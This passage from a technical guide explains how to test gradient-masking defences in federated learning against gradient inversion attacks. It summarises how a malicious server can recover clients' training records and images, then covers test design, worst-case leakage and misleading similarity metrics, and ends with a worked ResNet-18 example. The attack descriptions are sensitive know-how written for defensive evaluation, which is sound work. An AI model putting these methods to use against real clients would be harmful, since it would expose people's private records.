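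A pretrained VGG-16 begins with convolutional layers, so the same approach can recover only the features that enter the first fully connected layer. For batches of 16, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of up to 0.96 with the true features, but the attacker would still have to turn them into images.

A malicious server can do much more with tables of numbers. In *No More Guessing*, the server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so that they cut the data into parallel slices. It rescales the gradients of neighbouring neurons and subtracts one from the other to isolate the contribution of one slice. An algebraic test then shows whether the slice holds few enough records to separate exactly. If it holds too many, the server cuts it more finely in the next round. The attack recovered all 2,048 income records of a client in 11 rounds. An earlier attack had recovered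 nearly 1,000 after four rounds, but 30% of its output was wrong and the attacker could not tell which part. The new attack assumes that the client trains on its full dataset in every round and accepts whatever parameters it receives.

These results are compatible with the two reassuring studies, which mostly concern image networks that begin with convolutional layers. A phone that trains such a network for many local steps gets a lot of protection from its ordinary training settings. A bank that trains a fully connected network on customer records, with one step per round, can expect very little protection from its own.

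### Running the test

The test needs at least a mask-aware search and a learned attack like that of Wu and colleagues, which succeeded on gradients where mask-aware searches had failed. If the model begins with a fully connected layer, the tester should add an exact attack adapted to the missing gradient entries.

The search should also try parts of the gradient separately. When Du and colleagues matched the gradient of only one block of layers in GoogleNet, with 2.27% of the parameters, LPIPS was 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient (lower means a closer reconstruction). The smaller problem was easier to solve, and a mask that removes 98% of the values could in principle help an attacker in the same way.

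Each search needs several restarts from different random images. Wang and colleagues found that even under the most favourable conditions, DLG worked only with a lucky starting point. A real attacker cannot compare the results with the original, so they have to keep the result whose gradient matches best. The tester can also record the result closest to the original, as an upper limit on what the attacker could have achieved by choosing better among the restarts.

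The attacker may not know the batch size, but this gives little protection. When Bouros and Liavas searched for 32 images in a batch of 16, LPIPS improved from 0.161 to 0.034 in one version of the attack, because the extra images made up for duplicates. Searching for too few images made the results worse.

The test client should run the model in training mode, with the same starting weights and number of local steps as the deployment will use. The tester should then repeat the attack with the client taking a single step from the initial model, unless the client software prevents this. If clients will take part more than once, the attack should also combine the messages from as many rounds as a client will join, using the same data in each round if the client has only a small dataset.

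The tester should also run the same attack on two controls. The first is the undefended gradient ($p = 0$). If the attack fails there, it needs improvement before it can be used to judge the mask. The second is the fully masked gradient ($p = 1$), where the score of a learned attack or an image generator shows how much the attacker could have guessed without the gradient.

Average leakage is not enough to judge a setting, because some images in a batch can leak far more than others. Du and colleagues' own figures suggest this, although they defend averages on the ground that images in the same batch leak about equally. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1. In batches of 20, only 4% of images were recovered, but the most exposed image was recovered 47.5% of the time. With an image generator and batches of 100, the average LPIPS of 0.132 looks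 safe, yet the most exposed image still leaked 8.75% of the time.

The most exposed images may also be the most sensitive. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, unusual images leaked first because they activate neurons that few other images do. In a hospital, those could be the scans of patients with rare conditions.

Finding such images takes a large sample. If none of 50 images leaks, the true share that leaks could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 images. Huang and colleagues estimated that each attack takes a quarter of an hour on an RTX 2080 Ti. At that rate, attacking 300 images one at a time with ten restarts each would take 750 hours, which is a lot for one old card but manageable for a few modern ones.

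### Scores that mislead

SSIM can make a nearly perfect reconstruction look like a failure. Suppose the attack recovers every detail of an image but at a fifth of its true brightness. In the SSIM formula, the brightness and contrast terms each fall to about

$$\frac{2\times 0.2}{1+0.2^2} = 0.38$$

and the score, their product, is about 0.15. Multiplying every pixel by five restores the original. A photographic negative can score close to −1, although anyone can read it. A more general remedy than Kim and Park's brighter copies is to find the scale $a$ and shift $b$ that bring the reconstruction $x'$ closest to the original $x$,

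$$\min_{a,b}\ \lVert a x' + b - x\rVert^2$$

and to score the adjusted image. The tester should also match each reconstruction to the right original in the batch, and try small shifts in position, since an object that has moved a few pixels is still the same object.

LPIPS is less affected by such changes, but its scores have no fixed meaning, so a cut-off from one paper is no use in another project. The scores depend on which pretrained network computes them, and a network trained on photographs may measure the similarity of X-rays poorly. Du and colleagues call an image completely unrecognisable above 0.1, while Huang and colleagues could still recognise images at settings where the average was between 0.35 and 0.52.

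Both measures can also miss the secret, as SSIM did with ROG's generated robin. Text has the same problem. In an example from Du and colleagues, one wrong letter turns "mat" into "hat" and changes the meaning of a sentence about a cat.

A more direct test is to show people each reconstruction next to a line-up of the original and nine other images of the same class, and ask them to pick the original. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Running the attack at $p = 1$ shows whether the line-up itself accidentally reveals the original. If the secret is a diagnosis or a number on a sign, it is better to ask people for that.

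### A worked decision

Suppose a project trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, masks gradients by magnitude pruning, and can accept losing three points of accuracy. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that receives single-step gradients from batches of up to 32 images and knows the labels and the batch-normalisation statistics. Huang and colleagues measured all the figures needed.

Without pruning, accuracy is 93.37%, so the lowest accuracy within the budget is 90.37%. Accuracy falls by 2.80 points to 90.57% at $p = 0.9$ and by 3.45 points to 89.92% at $p = 0.95$, so 0.9 is the largest tested fraction within the budget.

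In the undefended control, the attack reconstructs single images with an average LPIPS of 0.19 and a best score of 0.02. Pruning at $p = 0.9$ raises these to 0.35 and 0.14. For batches of 32, it raises the average from 0.45 to 0.52 and the best score from 0.18 to 0.31. Huang and colleagues judged the images still recognisable at this setting, so the project should reject pruning alone for this attacker. A fraction slightly above 0.9 might also fit the accuracy budget, but they estimated that stopping the attack would take at least 0.999, which lowers accuracy by almost ten points.

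The published attack was not mask-aware, which strengthens the case for rejecting the setting. Had the images been unrecognisable, the project would still have had to run the stronger attacks before accepting the setting. The choice of cut-off also matters, because even the undefended averages would count as safe under the 0.1 limit of Du and colleagues.

To strengthen the setting, the project could withhold the batch-normalisation statistics, which is worthwhile anyway, but pruning at 0.9 adds almost no protection beyond that. InstaHide alone lowers accuracy by 3.33 points, just over the project's limit. Combining pruning with MixUp, which blends each image with three others before training, lowers it by only 2.00 points. In batches of 32, this combination raised the average LPIPS to 0.62 and the LPIPS of the best reconstruction to 0.37, so it is worth testing fully if clients always use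 batches of that size. For single images, the best reconstruction still scored 0.21, so a client that sometimes trains on one image at a time would need calibrated noise or secure aggregation instead.
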